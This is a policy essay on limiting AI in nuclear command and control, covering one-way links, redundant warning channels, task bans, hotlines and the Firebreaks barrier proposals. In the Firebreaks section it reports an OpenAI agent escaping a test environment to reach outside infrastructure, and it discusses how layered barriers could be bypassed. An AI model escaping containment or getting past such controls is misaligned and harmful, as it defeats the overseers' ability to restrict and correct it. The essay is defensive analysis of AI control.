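Physical separation means that no AI system has a connection it could use to send a command to a missile or read a launch code. Engineers can build a one-way link using an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. A missile silo could then send data about its equipment to an AI that predicts breakdowns but could not send anything back. Technicians would test any repair separately and install it by hand.

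This arrangement gives up some of what the military wants from AI. Software agents could not repair the launch network during a cyberattack, and an AI outside the network could not reroute an order around damaged links. Technicians could also carry in an infected update, as the Stuxnet attack showed. Still, an intruder would need human help or a physical opportunity, a much higher barrier than another password. The arrangement also makes it harder to delegate control to a machine, because a government would have to install new equipment before the machine could launch anything.

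Keeping AI disconnected from the missiles does not protect the president from bad information. An officer can see a false warning from an AI on a screen and relay it to the president by telephone.

### Warnings that fail separately

Keeping at least two complete warning channels, each with its own sensors, software and display, would prevent any single AI model from making them agree on a false alarm. In the earlier invented example, sending two sensors' data through one model raised the number of false alarms from 100 to 10,100.

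Two channels create a problem for the "always" half of the always/never rule. If each detects 99 per cent of attacks and both must agree, they will miss about 20 of 1,000 attacks. A third channel, with any two of the three enough to confirm an attack, would miss fewer than one in 1,000:

1 − (0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01) ≈ 0.0003.

It would also raise the number of false alarms from 100 to about 300, still far below 10,100. It would require a third warning system, and satellites and radars are expensive.

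The calculation assumes that the channels fail independently, which is difficult to achieve in software. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this with 27 versions of a program that decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile, each written by a different programmer from the same specification. In a million tests, two or more versions failed together 1,255 times, far more often than if their failures had been independent. Some inputs were hard for all the programmers to handle. AI models trained on similar data could share even more weaknesses, so at least one channel should probably use fixed rules or show officers the sensor readings directly.

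### Banning AI from named tasks

A ban can specify prohibited uses of AI more precisely than a pledge. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* advised against using AI for automated retaliatory launch and judged fully autonomous nuclear weapons highly risky. A government could also ban AI from handling launch codes and from making the final judgement that an attack is real. Reserving that judgement for humans would help prevent de facto AI control, provided that officers did not simply approve an AI's preliminary judgement.

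A ban that covers only AI would permit a system that launches by fixed rules, such as the automatic trigger that Soviet engineers designed. Governments should therefore ban any machine from ordering a nuclear launch, whatever software it uses.

Broader bans would rule out more useful applications of AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) identifies opportunities for AI in planning, predictive maintenance and nuclear surety, which means keeping weapons safe, secure and under control. AI might also catch false alarms. Kimball quotes the head of Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to its mission, so a general ban would mean removing tools that staff already use. A short list of forbidden tasks would be easier to adopt and would give up little, because there is no evidence that any state uses AI for the tasks at the top of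 the list.

### Giving people more time

If a country gave up launch on warning, officers could spend an hour rather than a few minutes checking an alarm. The Arms Control Association wants nuclear states to move away from prompt retaliation and to agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack.

How much a country would give up depends on where it keeps its weapons. In 2025, American silo missiles carried about 400 of roughly 1,770 deployed warheads, while submarine missiles carried about 970. Losing every silo missile would be a severe blow, but the submarines at sea could still retaliate. Russia keeps a larger share of its warheads on land and has less confidence that its submarines would survive, so it would give up more. Each side would give up less by only announcing the change, but a leader could reverse the announcement during an attack.

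Physical changes are more convincing. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American bombers and 450 older silo missiles off alert, and the Soviet Union answered with reductions of its own. Opponents worry that in a crisis, a country returning its missiles to alert might appear to be preparing an attack, which would give its rival a reason to strike before it finished. A longer delay, for instance from storing warheads away from missiles, gives people more time to decide but makes a race to return to alert more dangerous. A country whose submarines could survive an attack could stay out of that race.

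Governments can also gain time without taking missiles off alert by paying for mobile command posts and communications that survive an attack. These reduce the temptation to build a dead hand. Ending launch on warning without improving communications could increase that temptation, because leaders who expected to die in the first strike might want a machine to retaliate for them.

### Talking during a crisis

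A hotline could help if an AI caused an incident that looked like an attack. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that American and Chinese experts considered a case in which an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network. One government might then have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it. The experts want both governments to prepare for such cases, and the incident channel agreed in September is a step toward doing so. It could become a counterpart to the 1971 US–Soviet agreement on reporting accidents, which China never joined.

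A hotline works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The rival also has to believe the caller, and a government that had launched a deliberate cyberattack might falsely claim that its AI had acted without permission. AI-generated voices also make phone calls harder to authenticate. The Washington–Moscow hotline has always carried written messages, which are easier to authenticate and translate than speech.

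Agreeing beforehand on what evidence to share after an incident would help more than the red line itself. Two governments could decide which records they would share, how quickly, and what each would do while waiting for them. For instance, they could promise to disconnect the system involved and stop any cyber operations against the other's nuclear command.

### The Firebreaks proposals

The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* project, a partnership with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, applies the idea of a firebreak to nuclear operations. A firebreak is a strip of cleared land that stops a forest fire from spreading. The partners think having a "human in the loop" is necessary but cannot prevent every kind of accident. They plan to draw up a menu of specific policies with specialists in AI and nuclear operations, test them in tabletop exercises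 based on the American system, and then ask experts on other nuclear states whether the policies would work there.

One option is an automated barrier that blocks AI actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. The Arms Control Association has proposed it for technical talks between governments. If an AI tool drafted strike options for Strategic Command, for example, engineers could place a small fixed-rule program between the tool and the system that formats launch orders. The program would reject any message from the tool and accept only what an authorised person had entered on a separate terminal. Because the program would be short and its rules fixed, engineers could check every line.

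The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* argues for several layers of barriers to keep AI tools away from data and functions outside their job. It cites an incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and reached outside infrastructure. The incident shows why assurances about a model's behaviour are not enough, though it does not show that a language model could enter a nuclear network. If one barrier failed, an agent would still have to get past the next. The barriers need different designs, since one flaw could otherwise open all of them.

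Firebreaks protect best against unauthorised control, and they can enforce a ban on automatic launch until a government decides to remove them. They protect much less against de facto control. A program can confirm that an officer entered an order on the right terminal, but it can't detect whether the officer copied the AI's recommendation without thinking. A faulty firebreak could also block a genuine order, so the military would have to test it under wartime conditions, with damaged networks and missing staff. Some commanders would want a way to bypass it, and an intruder would then look for the bypass.

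### Would limits weaken deterrence?

Strategic Command's leaders have argued that AI strengthens deterrence. In 2024 General Cotton said that advanced AI and data analysis would "provide decision advantage and improve our deterrence posture". Perry World House quotes Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, as saying in August 2026 that the United States would focus on "rationally employable, limited options" to manage escalation in a war between great powers. Strategic Command wants AI to help plan such options. Without them, a president might have to choose between a very large strike and none, and an enemy might doubt that the president would order the large one.

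This is a good argument against banning AI from all nuclear planning, but it doesn't apply to most of the other measures. Keeping AI out of launch systems takes nothing away from planners, and independent warning channels make retaliation against a real attack more certain. Ending launch on warning does conflict with deterrence, though American submarines are probably enough to deter an attack without the silo missiles, unless AI makes the submarines much easier to find.

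Critics also object that limits would bind only the countries that obeyed them, since nobody can verify what software a rival uses. This is a serious objection to any measure that leaves a country weaker if its rival cheats. But an independent warning channel would benefit the United States even if Russia had none, because it would guard against a mistaken American launch. Governments could adopt such measures alone and negotiate only those that need a partner, such as a hotline.

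Some officials would rather wait to reach an agreement until they know what AI can do. Perry World House thinks this concern is real but often overstated, because militaries absorb new technology slowly and an agreement reached now would apply to capabilities that will keep changing for years. It adds that the standards and testing practices for commercial AI are already partly public, so negotiators could refer to them without exposing secret programmes. Waiting would also cost more, because separate channels and one-way links are cheaper to build into the new command network than to add after it enters service.

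North Korea is the hardest case because it would gain little from a pledge that did not remove its fear of a strike on its leaders. Its enemies could give it less reason to automate retaliation by abandoning plans for surprise strikes on its leadership. But South Korea regards the threat of such strikes as part of its own deterrent, and abandoning the plans would remove one thing that discourages Kim Jong Un from using nuclear weapons first.
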